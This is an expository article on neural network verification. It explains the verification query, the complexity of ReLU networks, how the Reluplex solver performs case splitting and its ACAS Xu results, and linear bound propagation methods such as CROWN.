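# Why numerical optimization displaced logical decision procedures in neural network verification

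## What a neural network verifier is asked to decide

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves mathematical statements about what a trained network computes. A typical statement covers infinitely many inputs, for example that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given photograph. Testing cannot establish this, because it covers only finitely many inputs and the network's answer can change between them. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or returns an input from the set that violates it.

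Such programs come from two traditions but answer the same question. Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) came out of automated logic and was the leading exact method of its day. The tools that now win the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, came out of numerical optimization.

### The query

Let N be the network, φ the set of allowed inputs and ψ the set of acceptable outputs. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) define the problem as proving that N(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ, or else providing a counterexample. Following the convention of logic solvers, they encode it in negated form, as the question of whether there is an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ. The verdict is *sat* if such an x exists, which means the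 property is false, and *unsat* if none exists, which means the property holds. Engineers therefore usually hope for *unsat*.

A verifier needs only one counterexample to answer sat, not a proof. An adversarial attack, which searches heuristically for inputs that produce a wrong output, may find one quickly. Unsat is the difficult part of verification because, as Brix and colleagues point out, a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

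### ReLUs and activation patterns

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to each result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z). A ReLU is active when its input z is at least 0, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is at most 0, in which case it outputs 0.

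The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network, so they account for all the difficulty. An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and fixing one turns the network into a single linear function. This function matches the network on the region of the input space where the ReLU inputs have the signs the pattern specifies, and linear inequalities describe that region. If the property is also linear, searching the region for a counterexample is a linear program (LP), the maximization or minimization of a linear function under linear constraints. LPs can be solved in polynomial time.

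Checking every activation pattern is difficult because n ReLUs have 2^n possible patterns. A verifier only has to consider both cases for unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the region. The other ReLUs each have an input that keeps the same sign throughout the region, so only one case applies.

### A network with two ReLUs

A very small network already has the problem. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

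- x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
- the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5

Both ReLUs are unstable, since z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square and cut it into four triangles, one for each activation pattern.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | y on this triangle | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
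| active | active | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, so the property holds and the correct verdict is unsat. For the stricter property y ≤ 1.5, the verdict would be sat. One counterexample is (1, 0), where both ReLUs output 1 and y is 2.

Solving an LP for each pattern is exact but infeasible with hundreds of unstable ReLUs. Interval arithmetic is much faster because it tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each value. The input ranges put z1 and z2 in [−2, 2], so each ReLU's output lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the property, which needs a bound of 2.5. It is loose because interval arithmetic treats z1 and z2 as independent. They cannot both equal 2, because their sum is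 2·x1, which is at most 2.

Interval arithmetic is a basic example of a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones, such as z1 = z2 = 2. Any property that holds for all behaviours of the relaxation also holds for the network, but a counterexample found in the relaxation may be spurious.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time and exact arithmetic. A verifier that only computes the interval bound is sound but incomplete, because it cannot settle whether y ≤ 2.5. A verifier that checks all four patterns is both sound and complete.

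### Deciding a formula and bounding a quantity

A logical decision procedure treats the query as a formula and looks for values that make it true. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. For the first ReLU above, either z1 ≥ 0 and the output equals z1, or z1 ≤ 0 and the output equals 0. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches over these choices and passes each set to a theory solver, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy the resulting linear constraints. If both ReLUs are active, the negated property y > 2.5 becomes 2·x1 > 2.5, which contradicts x1 ≤ 1, so the SMT solver withdraws a choice and tries another. It stops when it finds a satisfying assignment or has ruled out every combination.

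Numerical optimization computes an upper bound on the largest value of y over the input region. A bound of 2.5 or less proves the property without a search over choices. If the bound is 4, the verifier needs a lower one, which it can seek by tightening the relaxation or by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each. A bound also shows how far the proof is from success, which a yes-or-no answer does not. A bound of 4 misses the target by 1.5, and a method that reached 2.6 would miss it by 0.1. The verifier does not have to compute the maximum exactly, as long as it never underestimates it.

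Logical decision procedures and numerical optimization both use linear arithmetic. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs, first looks for any point that satisfies the constraints and can then move that point towards an optimum. Katz and colleagues note that a satisfiability check needs only the first phase. An optimizer, in turn, can represent the either/or of a ReLU exactly by adding a variable restricted to 0 and 1. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which requires finite bounds on the input of every ReLU. The two approaches differ in how they organize the search and in what they compute at each step.

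### Two standard tasks

Local robustness is the best-known property of an image classifier. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Given an image x with correct class t and a tolerance ε, the input set contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most ε. The property holds if t has the highest score on every image in this set. Its negation is a disjunction, since a counterexample needs only one other class to score at least as high as t, so a verifier can check the other classes one at a time. A proof applies only to this x and ε.

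The other standard task comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when an intruder comes near. Its designers computed the advice by dynamic programming, which produced a table of scores for each possible manoeuvre in millions of encounter states. The table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Removing entries to shrink it by a factor of 180 still left over 2 GB, while older avionics hardware required less than 120 MB. The designers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1000.

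Katz and colleagues verified a version made up of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, two variables that its designers had made discrete. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The lowest score marks the best advisory in these networks, whereas Julian and colleagues pick the highest.

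Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the inputs between them unchecked. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that cover whole regions of inputs. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower, the same form as y ≤ 2.5. Another requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex found a counterexample to a property about large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, confirming a discrepancy with the original table that simulations had also found. The developers planned to retrain that network.

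Another property is that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A sat verdict means that the network and the specification conflict, and someone must still decide which of the two to correct.

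Some ACAS Xu conditions are harder to express. Brix and colleagues give one that forbids either strong turn from having the lowest score when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The set of acceptable outputs is not convex, so no single system of linear inequalities describes it. The negation is easier to handle because it splits into two linear cases, one for each strong turn.

### How hard the question is

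In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues argued that deciding these queries is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one. The claim is correct, but each half of the original proof had a flaw. Sälzer and Lange (2021) identified and repaired both flaws in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

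To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that one with a short description exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which needs one bit per ReLU and leaves the checker a single linear program to solve. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also supplied the missing step. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial size, so every sat query has a short counterexample. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) observes that guessing the pattern and solving a linear program is the simplest case of a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 about formulas of real addition, and that verification researchers had been reproving it for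 a decade.

The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true/false literals to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 if the clause "a or b or c" holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of these expressions is the number of satisfied clauses, and the query is whether some input satisfies them all. But network inputs can take any real value, so the construction has to rule out values between 0 and 1. To do this, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for a small constant ε. Sälzer and Lange found that every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition; at x = 1/2, for example, the expression is 0. Their replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. An extended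 version of the Reluplex paper had meanwhile repaired this step differently, but kept the flawed argument for membership in NP.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, while proving that none exists is co-NP-complete. A sat verdict always has a short counterexample that anyone can use to check it. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true properties have no proof of polynomial length in any proof system.

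The problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks in which every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the one-layer result to any full-dimensional polyhedron of inputs and any threshold on the output, which is the form of the two-ReLU example. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time even after small random changes to every weight, so hard instances do not depend on finely tuned weights.

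These are statements about the worst case. A query with k unstable ReLUs needs at most 2^k linear programs, so it is easy when k is small, however large the network is. The number of inputs also matters. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that visits only the activation patterns that occur on a full-dimensional piece of the input space and solves a linear program for each. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n ReLUs, the number of pieces grows at most as n^(h·d), which is polynomial in n when h and d are fixed. They also prove that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of 3-SAT, is true, no algorithm can do much better on all networks.

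An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, so the expression comes to 50^30, or about 10^51, and the number of activation patterns is 2^300, or about 10^90. Neither figure predicts what happens in practice. Katz and colleagues often observed that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed the rest.

Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. There must therefore also be networks on which an optimization-based verifier's bounds stay too loose or its case splits multiply exponentially. Since worst-case complexity favors neither logical procedures nor numerical optimization, optimization must have displaced logical procedures because of how each performs on the trained networks and input regions that people verify in practice.

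## Reluplex and exact case splitting by a logical solver

Reluplex is an SMT solver whose arithmetic component works on ReLUs directly, whereas an ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two formulas. This change let a logical solver verify networks with 300 hidden units, up from about 20. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex from the standard DPLL(T) search architecture and the simplex method.

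### DPLL(T)

DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, searches for an assignment of true or false to each variable that satisfies a list of clauses. A clause is satisfied when at least one of its literals is true. If a clause has only one literal left, that literal must be true, so DPLL sets it and simplifies the other clauses, which may leave more clauses with a single literal. When no single-literal clauses remain, DPLL picks a variable and tries one value, then backtracks and tries the other if the first fails.

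DPLL(T) extends this search to formulas whose atoms are statements of a theory T, such as linear inequalities over the real numbers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple version. The solver replaces every distinct inequality with a true/false variable and runs DPLL on the result. This discards the arithmetic, so DPLL may set the variables for x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10 both to true. The theory solver therefore checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold at once. If they can, the verdict is sat. If not, the solver adds a clause that forbids the failed combination and runs DPLL again. The verdict is unsat once no assignment is left.

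An engineer can encode a network for such a solver by writing each ReLU as a disjunction of its active and inactive cases. In the two-ReLU example, y = r1 + r2, where r1 and r2 are the ReLU outputs. To search for a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, the engineer adds the constraint y ≥ 2.5. (The exact negation is y > 2.5, but the basic simplex method uses only non-strict bounds, and an unsat verdict on y ≥ 2.5 also covers y > 2.5.) The two disjunctions give four combinations, and the theory solver rejects all of them. Each rejection depends on both choices, because the encoding puts no upper limit on the output of a ReLU whose case is still open. A clause that mentioned only one ReLU would therefore be wrong, so the solver has to check all four combinations.

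Katz and colleagues note that the number of combinations for n unstable ReLUs grows towards 2^n in practice, not only in the worst case, which limits the disjunctive encoding to very small networks.

### The simplex method

George Dantzig developed the simplex method in 1947. It takes a set of linear equations and a lower and upper bound for each variable, either of which may be infinite. Each equation expresses one *basic* variable in terms of the *non-basic* variables, and together the equations form the *tableau*. The method starts with every variable at 0. The equations hold throughout, but some basic variables may lie outside their bounds.

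In an *update*, simplex changes a non-basic variable directly and adjusts the basic variables that depend on it. To bring a basic variable within its bounds, simplex finds a non-basic variable in its equation that can move in the needed direction without violating its own bounds, and swaps the roles of the two. This swap, called a *pivot*, solves the equation for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into every other equation. If the equation has no such variable, the constraints are unsatisfiable.

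For example, suppose both ReLUs are active, so that y = 2·x1, with x1 ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. At the start y is 0, which is below its lower bound, and x1 can still increase. Simplex pivots to get x1 = y/2, then sets y to 2.5. This makes x1 equal to 1.25, which is above its upper bound. Lowering x1 would require lowering y, which is already at its lower bound, so simplex returns unsat. The equation x1 = y/2 gives a short proof, because if y is at least 2.5, then x1 is at least 1.25, which contradicts x1 ≤ 1.

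A careless choice of pivots can cycle forever. Bland's rule prevents this by always taking the first eligible variable in a fixed order.

### How Reluplex treats a ReLU

Katz and colleagues moved the ReLU out of the true/false search and into the theory solver. They represented each ReLU with two variables, its input and its output, and added a new kind of atom to the theory for the constraint that the output equals max(0, input). A network and a linear property can then be written together as a conjunction, with no disjunctions to enumerate.

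Simplex allows a variable to violate its bounds temporarily. Reluplex also allows a pair to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* arranges the rules into the following procedure:

1. Run simplex on the equations and bounds alone. If they are unsatisfiable, so is the full query, because the ReLUs only add constraints.
2. If every pair happens to satisfy the ReLU relation, report sat.
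3. Otherwise pick a violated pair and repair it, either by changing the input to match the output or by changing the output to match the input. If the variable to change is basic, pivot it first.
4. If the same pair has needed too many repairs, split on it, with input ≥ 0 in one branch and input ≤ 0 in the other.
5. Go back to step 1, because a repair can push other variables out of bounds.

Without splitting, this loop might never end. Katz and colleagues counted every repair and every preparatory pivot on a pair, and split when the count reached 5, a number they chose by experiment. Splitting also makes the procedure complete, because only ordinary simplex problems remain once every ReLU has a fixed case.

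The table traces the query y ≥ 2.5. It omits the auxiliary variables that Katz and colleagues add for each equation, and for now it leaves out the derivation of tighter bounds.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | r1 | z2 | r2 | y | Still violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 2.5 |
| 1. Raise y, using r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | first ReLU |
| 2. Raise z1 to match r1, using x1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x1 ≤ 1, second ReLU |
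| 3. Lower x1, using x2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | x2 ≤ 1 |
| 4. Lower x2, using z1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | first ReLU |
| 5. Lower r1 to match z1, using r2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | second ReLU |
| 6. Raise z2 to match r2, using x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | first ReLU |
| 7. Lower r1 to match z1, using r2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | second ReLU |

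From step 4 on, the assignment is 0.5 short, and each repair moves the shortfall from one ReLU to the other. The shortfall cannot disappear, because the true maximum of y is 2 and the query requires 2.5. By step 7 the first ReLU has had three repairs and two preparatory pivots, so Reluplex splits on it.

Repairing violated ReLU constraints works better when a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with two ReLUs whose output equals its input, where the task is to find an input in [0, 1] with an output in [0.5, 1]. Reluplex finds a solution through updates and pivots, without splitting on either ReLU.

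### Deriving bounds and undoing splits

Each equation in the tableau gives bounds for its basic variable. Setting non-basic variables with positive coefficients to their upper bounds, and those with negative coefficients to their lower bounds, gives the upper bound. The opposite choices give the lower bound. This is interval arithmetic, but it is applied after pivots have rewritten the equations, so terms that cancel are already gone. For example, when both ReLUs are active, the rewritten equation y = 2·x1 gives y an upper bound of 2 instead of 4.

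With such bounds, Reluplex settles the query with one split and two cases instead of four. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, r1 = x1 + x2, so r2 = y − x1 − x2, which is at least 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so the second ReLU needs no split. Then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, r1 = 0 and r2 = y ≥ 2.5. The second ReLU is again active, so its input x1 − x2 would have to be at least 2.5, but it cannot exceed 2.

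Even that split is avoidable, because bounds alone prove the property. Since z1 is at most 2, r1 is at most 2, which forces r2 to be at least 0.5. By symmetry, r1 is also at least 0.5. Both ReLUs are then active, and y ≤ 2.

Bound derivation, a numerical technique, was the most effective part of Reluplex, the leading logical solver. Simplex implementations often use it sparingly because it takes a lot of computation, but in Reluplex the extra computation was worthwhile because every ReLU that it fixes removes a potential split. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot and went through the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. As a result, they often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs.

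If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch contains no solution. Reluplex then checks which split caused the contradiction. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once without trying their other cases. This is a simple form of conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT and SMT solvers, which usually also record the conflict as a learned clause.

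Another shortcut applies when a ReLU's input can fall only slightly below 0. Reluplex may raise the lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is real, but an unsat result no longer proves that none exists, because one may lie in the small range it removed.

### Floating-point arithmetic

SMT solvers normally compute with exact fractions, which rules out rounding errors. But each pivot multiplies and divides the coefficients, so numerators and denominators can become very long. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower than floating point, and a large network can require millions of pivots. They therefore used double-precision floating point in a modified version of GLPK, an open-source LP solver.

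To limit rounding error, Reluplex paused every 5,000 pivots and recomputed the basic variables from the original equations. If the results differed from the current values by more than 10⁻⁶ in total, it rebuilt the tableau from the original by a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* credits Reluplex with ensuring sound results in this way, but Katz and colleagues write that the technique "does not guarantee soundness". Their proof that Reluplex is sound and complete applies to its rules under exact arithmetic, not to the program they ran. Reluplex therefore already used rounded arithmetic before the field moved from logical solvers to numerical optimization, and rounding still affects how far anyone can trust a verdict.

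### Reluplex against general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. They chose two ACAS Xu networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each testing whether a particular output could reach a given constant. All eight were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
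|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The Reluplex paper attributes the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLUs. The experiment does not separate these two causes, nor does it show how the solvers perform on the harder unsatisfiable queries.

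The comparison with Gurobi shows that Reluplex beat one encoding of the problem, but it does not show that Reluplex beat optimization in general. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it did not have to split cases and timed out whenever it did. The encoding probably contributed to this. For each ReLU, Katz and colleagues used a variable b that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, with constraints such as r ≤ M·b, where M is a very large constant. An optimizer starts by letting b take fractional values. If M is 1,000,000, then b = 0.0000025 allows an output of 2.5 from an input of 0. This relaxation hardly constrains the network until the optimizer has fixed b, unless its preprocessing finds a smaller M. In the two-ReLU example, M = 2 would be enough.

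### The ACAS Xu properties

The main experiment tested ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks, some on nearly all 45 and others on a single network. Each row's time is the total for all the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 41 | unsat | 109.6 hours | 1,522,384 |
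| | 4 | timeout | | |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 35 | sat | 22.9 hours | 284,515 |
| | 1 | unsat | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsat | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | unsat | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
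| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 50.1 hours | 548,496 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | sat | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unsat | 27.7 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | unsat | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

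Reluplex returned an answer for 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property, in about ten days of computing. In each row of the results table, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks, was at most 69, far below the 300 ReLUs in each network. So the search avoided nearly all of the 2^300 activation patterns. But each split was slow. The totals in every row but one work out to roughly two to four splits per second, for networks that are tiny by the standards of image recognition.

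Reluplex took much longer to prove robustness over larger input regions. Katz and colleagues also tested the local robustness of one network at five points, with five tolerances each. At one point, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds for a tolerance of 0.01, in 221 seconds for 0.025, in 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and in 14,560 seconds for 0.1. Increasing the tolerance tenfold thus made the proof about 2,400 times slower. A larger region generally leaves more ReLUs unstable and loosens every bound. At another point, Reluplex proved robustness for tolerances up to 0.025 and found counterexamples for tolerances of 0.05 and above.

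They also tried a global version of robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to produce similar outputs. The query must contain two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and must cover the entire input domain. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Earlier SMT work on networks

Attempts to verify neural networks with SMT technology predate Reluplex. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces algorithmic verification back to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010). The networks of that period used smooth, S-shaped activation functions, which linear arithmetic cannot represent exactly. Pulina and Tacchella replaced the network with a relaxation, which they called an abstraction, and passed it to an existing solver,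 HySAT. If HySAT returned a spurious counterexample, they refined the abstraction and tried again.

Pulina and Tacchella's case study was a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand from its six joint angles, and the property to verify was that the prediction stays within a safe range. The network had only three hidden units and 141 training examples, according to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016). They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data and found that the retrained network stayed closer to the safe range.

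In a follow-up, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) evaluated the leading SMT solvers of the day on networks of this kind. Katz and colleagues report that this work handled networks with at most 20 hidden units. Leofante and colleagues, who include Pulina and Tacchella, agree that it handled networks with only tens of activation functions and that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks.

Reluplex changed the solver instead of approximating the network. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so the theory solver could represent it exactly and needed no refinement loop to remove spurious counterexamples. Reluplex could handle larger networks partly because they used ReLUs, which suit a linear solver far better than smooth activation functions do.

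### Limits of the tableau

Simplex is hard to speed up with parallel hardware. A processor can rewrite many rows of the tableau at once, but the choice of each pivot depends on the values the previous one produced, so millions of pivots form long chains that must run in order. Different branches of the case split can run on different processors, but the pivots within each branch must still run one after another.

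The tableau also grows faster than the network. Katz and colleagues' encoding of one ACAS Xu network has 305 equations, one for each ReLU input and each output. Each equation can involve any of 610 non-basic variables, so the tableau has about 186,000 coefficients. Doubling the number of ReLUs roughly quadruples that number, and a pivot may have to change a large share of the coefficients.

Convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, make the problem much worse. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 weights on a 28-by-28 greyscale image has only 288 weights, but it computes 21,632 values, each of which needs its own equation and ReLU pair. The same encoding gives a tableau with room for about 950 million coefficients. Nearly all of them are 0 at first, so a solver can store them compactly, but pivots substitute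 equations into one another and gradually fill in the zeros. The tableau cannot represent the fact that thousands of equations share the same weights. Leofante and colleagues recommended in 2018 that verification tools exploit this sharing.

The original Reluplex tool handled only fully connected layers. Katz and colleagues expected its treatment of ReLUs to extend to other piecewise linear layers, such as max-pooling, and its successor, Marabou, added support for more of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) works around the restriction by running the convolutional and pooling layers normally on one image and giving Reluplex only the fully connected layers that follow. For a handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that the label stays the same when each extracted feature changes by at most 0.2, and at 0.3 it found features that the network classifies as a 5. The proof does not cover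 changes to the pixels. To turn a counterexample into an image, *Conv-Reluplex* reverses the earlier layers by solving a linear program, and it discards the counterexample as spurious if the program has no solution.

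## Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation bounds a network's output by linear functions of its input. It computes these functions layer by layer from the network's weight matrices, without a tableau or pivots. The method is inexact because it replaces every unstable ReLU with a relaxation, so it may fail to prove a true property.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier knows that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. On this range the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with these three corners. Its sides give three linear constraints on the output r:

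- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ z
- r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). It is loosest at z = 0, where it allows an output of −ul/(u − l) although the true output is 0. Narrower limits on z make the triangle smaller, and a stable ReLU needs no relaxation.

This relaxation was first used to help a logical solver. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used a SAT solver to choose which ReLUs are active. Before each new choice, an LP solver checked whether the relaxed network could still produce a counterexample. Ehlers computed l and u with interval arithmetic, then tightened them by minimizing and maximizing each node's value under the relaxed constraints. The tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which may tighten the bounds further, so the process can be repeated.

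In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter used the same three constraints without the search. They wanted to train image classifiers with guaranteed robustness, which requires computing bounds for every training image many times. An LP solver was too slow, because the program has a variable for each activation and each image needs one program per wrong class. They used the dual instead, a second LP that accompanies every LP. Any feasible point of the dual gives a valid bound on the optimum of the original, though not always the tightest. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network produces such a point. With these bounds they trained a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits whose error provably stays below 5.8% when every pixel may change by up to 0.1.

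The backward pass applies each layer's weights as they are, so unlike the Reluplex tableau it preserves the weight sharing of convolutional layers.

### Substituting back to the input

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the top side of the triangle. The lower bound is a line a·z with slope a between 0 and 1, because the triangle's two lower sides do not form a single line. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU.

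CROWN computes an upper bound on an output y by working backwards from the last layer. At each ReLU layer it has an inequality y ≤ A·r + d, where r is the vector of ReLU outputs, A is a row of coefficients and d is a constant.

1. If the coefficient A_j is positive or zero, CROWN replaces r_j with its upper line s_j(z_j − l_j), where s_j = u_j/(u_j − l_j). If A_j is negative, a smaller r_j makes the right-hand side larger, so CROWN replaces r_j with its lower line a_j·z_j.
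2. The inequality becomes y ≤ B·z + d′. Here B_j is A_j·s_j or A_j·a_j, and d′ is d minus the sum of A_j·s_j·l_j over the ReLUs that received their upper line.
3. The layer computes z = W·r′ + b from the outputs r′ of the layer before it. Substituting this gives y ≤ (BW)·r′ + d′ + B·b, which has the same form as the inequality at the start.

For an active ReLU both lines are z, and for an inactive one both are 0. When the substitution reaches the input x, the bound is y ≤ A·x + d. If each input lies within ε of a centre c, the right-hand side is at most A·c + d + ε(|A_1| + |A_2| + …), so maximizing it requires no solver. Exchanging the upper and lower lines in the same procedure gives a lower bound on y.

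In the two-ReLU example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Both coefficients of y = r1 + r2 are positive, which gives

y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

CROWN gives an upper bound of 3 on y, compared with 4 from interval arithmetic and a true maximum of 2. Its bound is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels when CROWN substitutes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. But 3 is still above 2.5, so the property y ≤ 2.5 remains undecided.

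CROWN needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. It computes them by treating each layer in turn as the output and substituting backward. In a network with m layers of n neurons, each step back multiplies two n-by-n matrices, and layer k needs about k steps. The total is about m²/2 matrix products for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds, or O(m²n³) operations. For an ACAS Xu network, this comes to 42 products and at most about 5 million multiplications, roughly as many as thirty Reluplex pivots require if each rewrites the whole tableau. A Reluplex query can take millions of pivots, but it ends with a verdict, whereas one run of CROWN gives only a bound.

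DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses the same kind of substitution but comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of how to analyze a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes DeepPoly's treatment of the ReLU as an abstraction over polyhedra.

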